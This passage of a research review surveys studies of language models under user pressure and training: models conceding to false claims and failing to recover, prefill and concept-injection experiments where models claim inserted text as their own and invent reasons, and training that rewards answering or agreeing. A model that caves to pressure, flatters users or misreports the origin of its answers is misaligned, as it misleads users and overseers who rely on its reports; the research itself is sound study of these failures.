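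Shapira and colleagues' results point more towards models revising their answer than knowingly conceding. The two findings are compatible, because a single claim in a multiple-choice test may work differently from 25 turns of argument. The difference matters for carry-over because a model that concedes while its reasoning still contains the truth should recover more easily. The *SPINE* conversations ended at the first collapse, so they can't show whether models recover more easily in such cases.

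### After the model gives in

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested what happens when the pressure ends. A user argued for a chosen wrong answer with increasing force, and then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman measured what remained of the effect as:

gap = p(wrong answer after the attempted repair) − p(wrong answer with no pressure)

Seven open models each answered two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. The table shows how many of the 14 returned to normal under a strict test of accuracy and answer probabilities.

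| Attempted repair | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| User says the claim was wrong | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | 11 |
| The history is deleted | 14 |

The strict test counts small remaining effects as failures, but the average effect was large. After a request to ignore the pressure, the probability of the wrong answer was still 30 percentage points above normal on average. Mentioning the wrong answer without a user arguing for it left a gap of only 5 to 17 points. The results varied widely, with a gap of 66 points for Mistral 7B on difficult academic questions and 1 point for Qwen2.5 7B on common misconceptions.

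The conversations contained both the user's claims and the model's own concessions, and Shnaidman could not separate their effects. The own-answer effect suggests one way they might combine. The model's tendency to stick to its previous answer favors the correct answer at first, but once the model gives in, the same tendency could make it keep the wrong one.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) find in *Knowledge After Collapse* that this persistence depends heavily on the model. They used questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, pressed the model until it adopted a particular false answer, and then continued from that point in separate copies of the conversation. Llama 3.2 3B recovered the right answer in 16 of 46 cases with the full history, and in 42 of 46 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral reply. The corresponding differences for the Qwen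 and DeepSeek models they tested were not statistically significant. Six larger models gave the right answer in 79 of 87 cases with the history still present, about as often as in a new conversation.

A model that doesn't recover may have stopped endorsing the falsehood but lost confidence. In an earlier set of 126 cases with the full history, Dutta and colleagues counted 68 right answers, 20 repetitions of the false claim, 36 replies that abstained or hedged, and two other answers. Scoring only whether the model was right would have grouped the replies that abstained or hedged with the repeated falsehoods.

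Models repeated the false claim in 70 of 167 cases when the history stated it as fact and kept the model's concession, but in only 13 when the history labeled it an unverified quotation. The label also served as a warning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing where the claim came from. It still gives some reason to think that marking an invented birthday as a guess in an agent's notes would make the agent less likely to repeat it.

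Adding neutral conversation didn't reduce accuracy. In milder disagreements, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in 24 of 47 cases immediately and in 33 after five unrelated exchanges. The sample is small, but the change is the opposite of that in the human experiments, where people became more likely to report invented details after a long delay.

Starting again in a new conversation has a drawback too. Whenever a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues tried asking the question twice without the history and using the new answer only if both attempts agreed. This removed the few persistent falsehoods, but in a separate set of 200 cases where the user's correction was right, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to zero.

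All of these tests repeat the question on which the model gave in, sometimes in different words. No study found so far measures whether the model then relies on the falsehood when answering related questions, or gives in more easily on unrelated ones. For example, after a user has convinced a model that the scientist was born on 3 July, a researcher could ask for the scientist's star sign, or have the user dispute the capital of Australia. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier work in which yielding often persisted over later turns and conversational context alone could increase sycophancy. Neither finding separates the effect of having given in from that of a longer conversation with the same user.

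## Whether models can tell their own answers from inserted text

If people form false memories because they misjudge where a memory came from, the closest equivalent in a language model would be mistaking inserted text for its own. Most of the relevant experiments test whether a model can tell who wrote a piece of text. A model that passes such a test could still be wrong about whether it recalled its answer or made it up, which also matters when a model is forced to answer.

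In the word-pair experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, models that lost track of who had supplied a word mostly credited the user. Without feedback on their judgments, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. They therefore named the user as the source about 69% of the time, although the user had supplied only half of the words. Llama 3.3 70B could tell the two sources apart fairly well, but most of the other models hardly could. People show a similar bias with such word pairs, often mistaking words they imagined for words they read. A model with this bias might later treat a birthday it invented as something the user had told it.

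### Disowning an inserted word

A prefill is text that someone else inserts at the start of a model's reply, as if the model had written it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefills to test nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked each model to name the word that a sentence brought to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of its answer. The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

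Lindsey then altered the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes each piece of text. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then used a technique called concept injection, adding this pattern to the activations for the original sentence to introduce the idea of bread before the inserted word appeared. This made the model more likely to say it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason for having thought of it.

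The timing of the injection mattered. When Lindsey injected the concept after the inserted word, during the user's question, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word about as often as it did without the injection. The model seems to use its activations from before the word to judge whether the word was its own. Lindsey also injected unrelated concepts to check whether any interference would have the same effect. He also checked that the model could still copy the sentence it had read.

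Each model saw 50 pairs of a sentence and an inserted word. The injection reduced disavowals most in Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and less in many of the other models. These are best-case results, because Lindsey compared the models at the injection strength and location that worked best for each.

A separate test gives some idea of how unreliable such abilities are. Lindsey told the models that researchers might plant a thought and asked whether they detected one. Opus 4.1 detected the planted thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials, again at the best settings. In 100 trials with no planted thought, it never reported one.

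The prefill experiment shows that a model can claim an answer it never gave and invent a reason for it, much like a person with a false memory. But Lindsey had to alter the model's activations to produce this error, which a user pressing for a birthday can't do. Without the injection, the models usually identified the source of the answer correctly.

### What the models notice

Researchers disagree about whether detecting an injected concept amounts to self-knowledge. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), some models detect injected concepts accurately, but it is unclear whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and then report it. The paper also describes Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying the concept, often naming a common word instead.

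In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three small open models had to locate a concept injected into their activations at one of several words. When the researchers instead swapped in a different word and left the activations alone, the models located it in at most about 11% of trials. This suggests that their ability to locate injected concepts depends on abnormal activations rather than odd wording.

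Whether this counts as introspection matters less for carry-over, because even a crude detector of abnormal activations could help a model reject words it had not chosen. But a forced guess involves no tampering, so there is no obvious reason it would trigger such a detector.

Whether models report what they detect also depends on training and prompting. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models played the assistant character they had learned after pretraining. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting a concept earlier in the context had a negligible effect on a Qwen model's answers about whether anyone had done so. After reading an explanation of how it might access its earlier states, the model detected 39.9% of injections, with false alarms in 0.8% of cases. So a model that gives a poor account of an earlier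 answer may give a better one if asked differently.

### Whole replies in newer models

A random inserted word is easy for a model to detect. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more plausible insertions. They asked models simple preference questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favoring the other option and asked the model whether it had written everything attributed to it.

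Claude Opus 4.5 detected 35% of the insertions in its reasoning, but only about 9% of those that were complete earlier replies. It never flagged text it had written itself. In about 63% of the cases with an inserted reply, it claimed the reply as its own and stuck to the opinion in it. In another 28%, it claimed the reply but went back to its usual preference. These cases are closer than the reasoning insertions to the birthday conversation, where a user returns to an earlier answer.

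Opus 4.5 did better with the strongest prompting, detecting 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. However, warning models about prefills also made them more likely to deny writing text that was their own. When models weren't asked about insertions and only had to continue a conversation in which another source had written one of their replies, they almost never mentioned it.

Models detect inserted text partly from superficial cues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to flag it. In longer programming tasks, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. This affects how to question a model about an invented birthday, because if the user first reveals that the date is wrong, the model may disown it for that reason rather than because it can tell how the date came about.

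### Less uncertainty on a model's own text

Models can also react to their own text without commenting on it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured this in *From Simulation to Enaction* using the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one word and high when it spreads the probability over many. Two equally likely words have an entropy of 0.69 nats.

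Five models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The ranking changed with the reader, so it is unlikely that one model simply wrote more predictable text. Llama 3.1 70B showed no such gap before it was trained as an assistant.

The gap grew with model size, from essentially zero in models with about 2 billion weights to 0.1–0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. In a 32-billion-weight model with snapshots from several stages of training, the gap first appeared after fine-tuning on example replies, and only for text presented as the assistant's. Later training on preferences extended it to text presented in other ways.

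Surprise is part of the explanation. A model usually finds its own words unsurprising, because it chose them from its own probabilities. When Asvin G. and Lindsey altered the activations that represent how surprising the latest word was, the model's uncertainty about the next word changed. Surprising words made it less certain than unsurprising ones did.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to report explicitly whether its reply contained inserted text. They told the model there was a 50% chance that someone had written the beginning of its reply, and asked for a verdict after it had answered. One question asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and the inserted text began "Haggis is". Across five subjects, the model assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the verdict that its reply contained inserted text.

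They then replaced the model's stored activations for the open question with those for a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four of the five subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. They could also do the reverse and make the model disown an answer it had chosen freely. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer, just before the verdict. The model therefore appears to compare its answer with a record stored at the question, and to do so only when it has to report.

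This comparison and the change in entropy rely on different mechanisms. When the researchers applied only the part of the replacement that lay along the directions representing entropy and surprise, the model's verdict did not change. Applying only the rest changed the verdict as much as the full replacement did. A model could therefore become more certain after reading its own words but fail to identify them as its own when asked, or identify them without becoming more certain.

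Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored record as the model's intention, but the activations they replaced also represent the question. A reply that begins "Haggis is" looks normal after a request to describe haggis and odd after a request to think of any food, whatever the model had planned to say. Lindsey's earlier experiment is better evidence for intentions because it included a check that the model could still read the original sentence.

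### Whether a forced guess looks intended

Unlike a prefill, which someone else writes, a forced guess comes from the model itself. When a user presses a model for a birthday and it replies "3 July", its own activations lead up to that date. If the model later compared the date with those activations, there might be no mismatch, so it might accept the guess as an answer it had meant to give. The mechanism that protects a model from inserted words would then not protect it from its own inventions. Neither Lindsey's experiments nor those with Asvin G. tested this hypothesis.

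The contrast with prefills may be smaller than it sounds. If two transcripts are identical, but a researcher inserted "3 July" in one and the model chose it in the other, a model that has only the transcript is in the same state in both cases. It can detect only that a reply is unlikely given what came before, not that someone inserted it.

Whether a model can disown an invented birthday therefore depends on how strongly it was inclined towards that date. "Bread" is easy to disown because it is a very unlikely response to most sentences. An invented birthday could be one of many dates to which the model gave about equal probability. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays suggest that it had no firm plan to give any of them. But Asvin G. and Lindsey found that assistant models often settle on one topic before they begin to write, even when the question leaves the choice open. A model that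 has settled on a guess in this way might have trouble distinguishing it from an answer it knew.

If forced guesses look intended to a model, experiments that insert false answers will underestimate how firmly models stick to answers they invent. Gemma 3 12B, for example, might have kept more of the wrong answers inserted in the even-number test if it had already been likely to give them.

Even if a model recognizes a guess as its own, it may not be honest about it. For example, it can truthfully say that it meant to answer "3 July" but falsely claim that it knew the date. Similarly, people in Lane and Zaragoza's experiment could remember describing an item and still believe they had seen it.

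### Recalled and invented answers

A model can avoid that false claim only if recalling a fact differs internally from making one up. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a difference in two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers gave each model 12,293 factual prompts and grouped the wrong answers by how they arose.

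Some wrong answers about a person draw on what the model has learned about them. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text. Other wrong answers have little connection to the person, as when a model gives Portland as the birthplace of an obscure Brenda Johnston. To tell these apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They counted an error as based on a learned association if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers.

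They then tested how well various signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Errors with little connection to the person | Errors based on a learned association |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the answer to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations just before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
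| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The signals therefore mostly show whether the model is using something it has learned about the person, not whether the answer is true. Cheang and colleagues found that 94% of answers about the least-known people and things were errors with little connection to the subject. An invented birthday for a little-known computer scientist is probably this kind of error, so there is likely to be a usable sign inside the model that it is guessing. Forcing an answer about someone famous is riskier, because a false association can look almost the same inside the model as a real memory.

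A model may not use a signal that researchers can read, but the useful signal can influence what a model says. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decline questions on which it had made errors of the Brenda Johnston kind. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it in the same way on errors of the Obama kind, it declined only 33% of new ones.

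All of these measurements cover the moment of answering, with no user refusing to accept "I don't know". Pressure might leave the signal intact and only stop the model from acting on it. If so, the model could still admit later that it had guessed. But the signal depends on the original text, so it would be lost if an agent's notes kept only the date.

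## Experiments that train models to answer

An internal sign that a model is guessing is of little use if training has taught the model to answer anyway. Several groups have rewarded models for right answers, or fine-tuned them on examples in which every question gets an answer. They then tested whether the models still abstained and whether they retained their earlier knowledge.

### Rewards for correct mathematics

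Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. A right answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned nothing. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 word problems, 246 altered competition problems, and 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know.

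After training, the models abstained on 0 to 16% of these questions, depending on the model and the test. Shi and colleagues call the drop in abstention the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also abstained less after training, but they had started at only 20% or below, averaged over the three tests.

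The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these problems by altering ordinary ones, for instance by deleting a number needed to solve them. The table shows how often each model abstained after standard training and after training that included unanswerable problems.

| Model | Word problems | Competition problems | Factual questions |
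|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

Losses in accuracy on solvable problems were mostly small. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 88% on school mathematics and stayed at 70% on a harder set. The largest losses, of up to 10 percentage points, were on a competition with only 40 problems.

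The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly learned to abstain on mathematics. It needed 30% unanswerable problems before its average abstention rate reached about 90%. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces, and this model may almost never have produced "I don't know".

Teaching models to abstain can reduce accuracy much more when the questions are about facts. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for information before answering. With no unanswerable questions in training, the agents abstained 0.5% of the time and got 47% of answers right. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, they abstained 52% of the time and accuracy fell to 31%. They probably gave up many right answers along with the wrong ones, because an agent may have no clear sign that its search has failed, whereas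 a missing number in a mathematics problem is visible.

### How general the habit is

None of the training problems used by Shi and colleagues asked about facts nobody knows, such as the whereabouts of aliens. Yet rewarding answers in mathematics reduced abstention on factual questions, and rewarding abstention in mathematics increased it. Learning to notice that a problem lacks a number doesn't teach a model which facts are unknown, but a general readiness to answer or abstain can transfer between subjects, and it seems to have done so in both cases.

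The transfer is good evidence that the models' threshold for answering changed. The factual test did not measure whether they could tell which factual questions to decline, because every question in it was unanswerable. A model that replied "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would have scored 100%.

The habit may also depend on the prompt. Shi and colleagues added the line offering "I don't know" to the training questions as well, so standard training may have taught the models to ignore that particular offer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to abstain by training on data in which half of the prompts contained such an instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. A habit can therefore carry over from mathematics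 to factual questions and still disappear when one line of the prompt changes.

### Rewards for correct facts

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, applied the same kind of reward to factual questions, which are closer to the birthday example. They used a method in which the model makes several attempts at each question and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

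Here r is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and makes eight attempts, of which two are right, three are wrong and three are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If none of the eight is right, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

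Training with this reward can therefore make abstaining less likely but never more likely. It discourages each wrong answer just as much, but reinforcing a correct date also makes the model more likely to give a date at all, including a wrong one. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that abstention fell to nearly zero under a two-level reward of this type but was preserved under a reward that ranked abstention above a wrong answer.

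Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions people had typed into a search engine, then tested it on these and on questions about other subjects. The table compares it with the same model without this training, which they told to abstain when uncertain.

| Test questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 23.0% → 37.0% | 44.5% → 63.0% | 32.5% → 0% |
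| Trivia | 49.7% → 64.2% | 33.3% → 35.8% | 17.0% → 0% |
| Biomedicine | 43.2% → 60.7% | 35.0% → 39.3% | 21.8% → 0% |

The model stopped abstaining even on subjects outside its training, but showed no sign of losing knowledge. On the search queries, it had been right on 34% of the questions it chose to answer. After training, it answered all of them and was right on 37%. This is consistent with a lower threshold for answering combined with better answers. Gao and colleagues did not report the models' confidence, so some loss of discrimination is also possible.

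The same reward reduced errors in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model had abstained on only 6% of the search queries before training, so its abstention rate could not fall much further. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 56%, and its wrong answers fell from 55% to 44%.

### Whether models still notice that a question has no answer

Reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, get much of their training from problems with checkable answers. In *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 sets of questions, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared two of these models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar disadvantage across six pairs of models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*.

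Such pairs can differ in more than the reward, so snapshots taken during the training of a single model are more informative. Kirichenko and colleagues tested snapshots of Tülu 3, an open model. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example replies and human preferences, then got worse in the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct work. But *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) found no such drop in OLMo 3. Asked for 500 biographies, the model declined 9 after learning from example replies, 200 after preference training and 229 after training on verifiable rewards. Training on verifiable rewards evidently doesn't have to reduce abstention, and its effect probably depends a good deal on what else the developers include in training.

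The models' reasoning gives some indication of what changes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question and then gave a definite final answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified what information was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but then continued reasoning and often answered.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for the same awareness in five reasoning models' activations. The models abstained on 17% to 54% of unanswerable mathematics problems, although the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Simple classifiers trained on the activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. When the researchers interrupted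 the reasoning, the models could often explain what was wrong with a problem they would otherwise have answered.

This is evidence that the models' main fault is a low threshold for answering, since they had the information they needed to abstain. However, Liu and colleagues did not test the same models before their reasoning training. The signal might have been stronger then, which would mean the training also harmed discrimination.

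### Inventions that earn a reward

Rewarding a model's final answer also reinforces whatever the model wrote before it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested whether models come to believe false statements from their own reasoning. In the paper's example, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, corrects itself, and still earns the full reward for naming the right mountain.

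They trained six open models on two sets of questions, one about stories and one about general knowledge. From attempts with a right final answer, they extracted false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one of four options. They then measured how training changed the models' choices:

score = (average rate of choosing the falsehood afterwards) − (rate just before)

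The score averaged 4.83 percentage points for falsehoods from rewarded attempts and 0.17 for falsehoods that the models produced on questions outside the training set. All six models showed the effect. They also became an average of 7.23% less likely to abstain when asked about a rewarded falsehood.

It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the statement in its reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by less than 0.1 points on average. The retracted falsehoods are the nearest parallel in training to the invented events that people first rejected and later reported. The reward resembles an interviewer's approval, although the grader gave it only for the final answer and reinforced the falsehood by accident.

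An increase of under five points is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that picks a falsehood from a list won't necessarily produce it without the list. But they found that the probability of the model writing the falsehood in reply to the original question also rose sharply after the rewarded attempt.

The comparison shares a weakness with the human experiments. The models never trained on the questions that produced the unrewarded falsehoods, so some of the difference may come from practising the question rather than from rewarding the false statement. The experiment shows that training can make a model's own inventions persist, but it doesn't show whether forced inventions persist more or less than spontaneous ones, because no one pressed the models to make these statements.

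### Training on facts a model does not know

Fine-tuning on example answers can pressure a model to answer even though it awards no points. If an example gives 3 July as the birthday of somebody the model has never encountered, training pushes the model to produce that date without a basis for it. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning models on more facts they didn't know led them to make more errors on facts they had known.

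In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment and looked for the cause. They tested the model on each fact 20 times with varied prompts, and counted the fact as known if every answer was correct and as unknown if none was. They then trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

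Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so the drop came from the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

They reduced the loss to about 2 points with self-distillation, a method that keeps a model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy of itself. The copy comes from a point where the model has learned the question format but none of the new facts. Training then minimizes:

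total loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

The task loss is lower when the model gives the answers in the training data. The distillation loss, weighted by λ, is lower when the model's probabilities resemble the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the distillation loss, so the method didn't preserve old knowledge by preventing new learning. The method also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, where accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak instead of 7.4.

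### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss. The first is behaviour cloning, which John Schulman, then at OpenAI, proposed in a 2023 talk. Every question in the fine-tuning examples has an answer, so a model may learn to answer regardless of whether it has the relevant information. The second is that a model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The third is interference, where learning a new fact disturbs the model's record of similar facts.

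To separate these explanations, the researchers taught the model which countries many fictitious places were in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena). Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, and it learned both completely. If a habit of answering or a shortage of capacity caused the forgetting, learning either kind should have done similar damage.

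They did not. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names resembled real ones, and by no more than 4 points at any scale when they were random identifiers. The researchers also made two kinds of intermediate name by replacing parts of the realistic names with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind were to those of real cities before training, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. With 10,000 new facts, the damage rose in step with the similarity:

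| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simple model of memory explains why. If all facts share one store, then learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the answer for Milan:

change in Milan's score for Greece = push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

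The model forgets Milan if these small changes add up to enough for Greece to overtake Italy. A random identifier pushes just as strongly, but it overlaps little with Milan.

The overlap may partly come from spelling, because the realistic names share pieces of text with real ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that a related spread of errors depends more on similar wording than on similar meaning. They trained a model on reasoning tasks about fictitious people it did not know, then tested it on tasks about people it did know. Accuracy fell by about 17 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by about 7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

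Dang and colleagues also give some reason to think that the old facts are not erased. After training on unknown facts, the model paid less attention to the name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. Accuracy recovered much more when the researchers put known facts at the end of training than when they mixed the same facts in throughout, and it improved even for kinds of fact that the final batch did not include. Kaplan and colleagues likewise allow that some of the loss may be a failure to retrieve facts that the model still stores. Whether the facts are erased or just not retrieved, the damage differs from a lower threshold for answering, because the model gets wrong what it used to get right, and a stricter threshold would not bring back the right answer.

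### Training only on what a model knows

The tests with fictitious places are evidence against behaviour cloning as the cause of forgetting, but they don't test its most direct prediction, that a model with a habit of answering should answer more of the questions it knows nothing about. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on known facts, where a willingness to answer does no harm, but not abstention. Gao and colleagues measured abstention and found that ordinary fine-tuning on answers, with no reward for guessing, reduced it to zero in both of their models on every test.

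Becker and colleagues tested the prediction more closely by varying how many of the facts in the training examples the model already knew. They broke each example reply into claims and asked the untrained model several questions about each to see whether it could recall the claim consistently. They then built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 examples of declining to answer. They deliberately changed only the share of known claims among those that required factual knowledge. The table shows how the resulting models wrote 500 biographies.

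| Known claims in training | Biographies declined | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of examples of declining, yet the one trained only on known claims declined far more often. This is direct evidence that training on unknown facts lowers the answering threshold. The second model also made about 1,600 more correct claims and about 4,000 more incorrect ones than the first, so only around 28% of the additional claims were correct. Forgetting alone would not explain why it made so many more claims. However, the training answers got somewhat shorter as the share of known claims fell, and Becker and colleagues ran this test on only one small model.

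Their full method removes unknown claims from the training replies and rewrites what is left, sometimes as a refusal. In a test that mixed real concepts with made-up ones, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning declined 44% of the unanswerable questions and about 12% of the answerable ones. The new method raised these figures to 66% and about 27%. Raising the model's threshold for answering would have had about the same effect, so the model did not clearly get better at telling the two kinds of question apart. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) proposes weighting each training example in proportion to how well the model already knows the fact, and also training the model to say "I don't know" for facts it lacks.

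## Experiments that train models to agree or to invent

Training that rewards answers makes models answer more, and it may also cause faults that were not rewarded. A model that learns to agree with users might become overconfident even when no user has stated a view, and a model that learns to make things up might start to lie about other subjects. Several groups have trained models to agree, to sound warm or to state falsehoods, and then tested whether other behavior changed.

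### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) directly tested whether learning to agree damages calibration. Sahoo gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 3,000 trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. During reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 point for contradicting the user, and earned 0.2 for a noncommittal reply. It earned up to half a point more for using words such as "definitely". For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned a second copy on correct answers to the same questions and left a third unchanged.

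All three then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on school subjects and moral scenarios, with no user suggesting an answer.

| Training | Right | ECE | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Rewards for agreeing | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The ECE rose by 0.006 compared with the untrained model, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 38% of the time (p = 0.38). These figures therefore don't show the "calibration collapse" of the title. Sahoo acknowledges this and uses "collapse" for where the trend might lead with more training. After a correction to the probabilities, fitted on 200 of the questions, the model rewarded for agreeing was better calibrated than the untrained one, with an ECE of 0.042 against 0.060.

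The result is not very reassuring either, because the training may hardly have worked. Sahoo doesn't report how often the model agreed with users afterwards. Before training, it corrected the user in two of the three replies that Sahoo inspected, and the training lasted only 750 steps. The training could also reward replies that corrected the user, because a reply counted as agreement if it contained the planted answer and none of a short list of words such as "incorrect". For example, the model could earn the full point by writing that the person the user had named was an actor, not a painter.

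Even if the training worked, the test could have missed its effect. Sahoo estimates that detecting such a small difference would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions, and the experiment covered only one model. It measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the letters A to D, but the reward encouraged confident wording. The model might have started to sound surer in ordinary replies while these probabilities stayed the same.

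### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that training five models to use a warmer tone reduced their accuracy. The preprint appeared in July 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers used GPT-4o to make the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned the models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then asked them about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

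On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for instance that the capital of France is London, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

Warmth is related to pressure to please, since both discourage a model from contradicting the user. People who want to seem kind often soften hard truths, and a model may learn both habits from their writing. But warmth is not pressure to answer, since a warm chatbot can tell the user with the form that it is sorry and doesn't know the birthday. Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors, so their results don't show whether the warm models abstained less or became worse calibrated. The errors on plain questions are the most relevant here, because those users had expressed no view for the model to agree with.

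To check whether warmth was responsible, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that conclusion. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original replies, and training on it did about as much damage as training on the warm version. Llama 3.1 8B's score on common misconceptions, for example, fell from 74% to 65% with either version. The researchers attribute most of the loss to the mismatch between the long chats used for training and the short factual questions used for testing.

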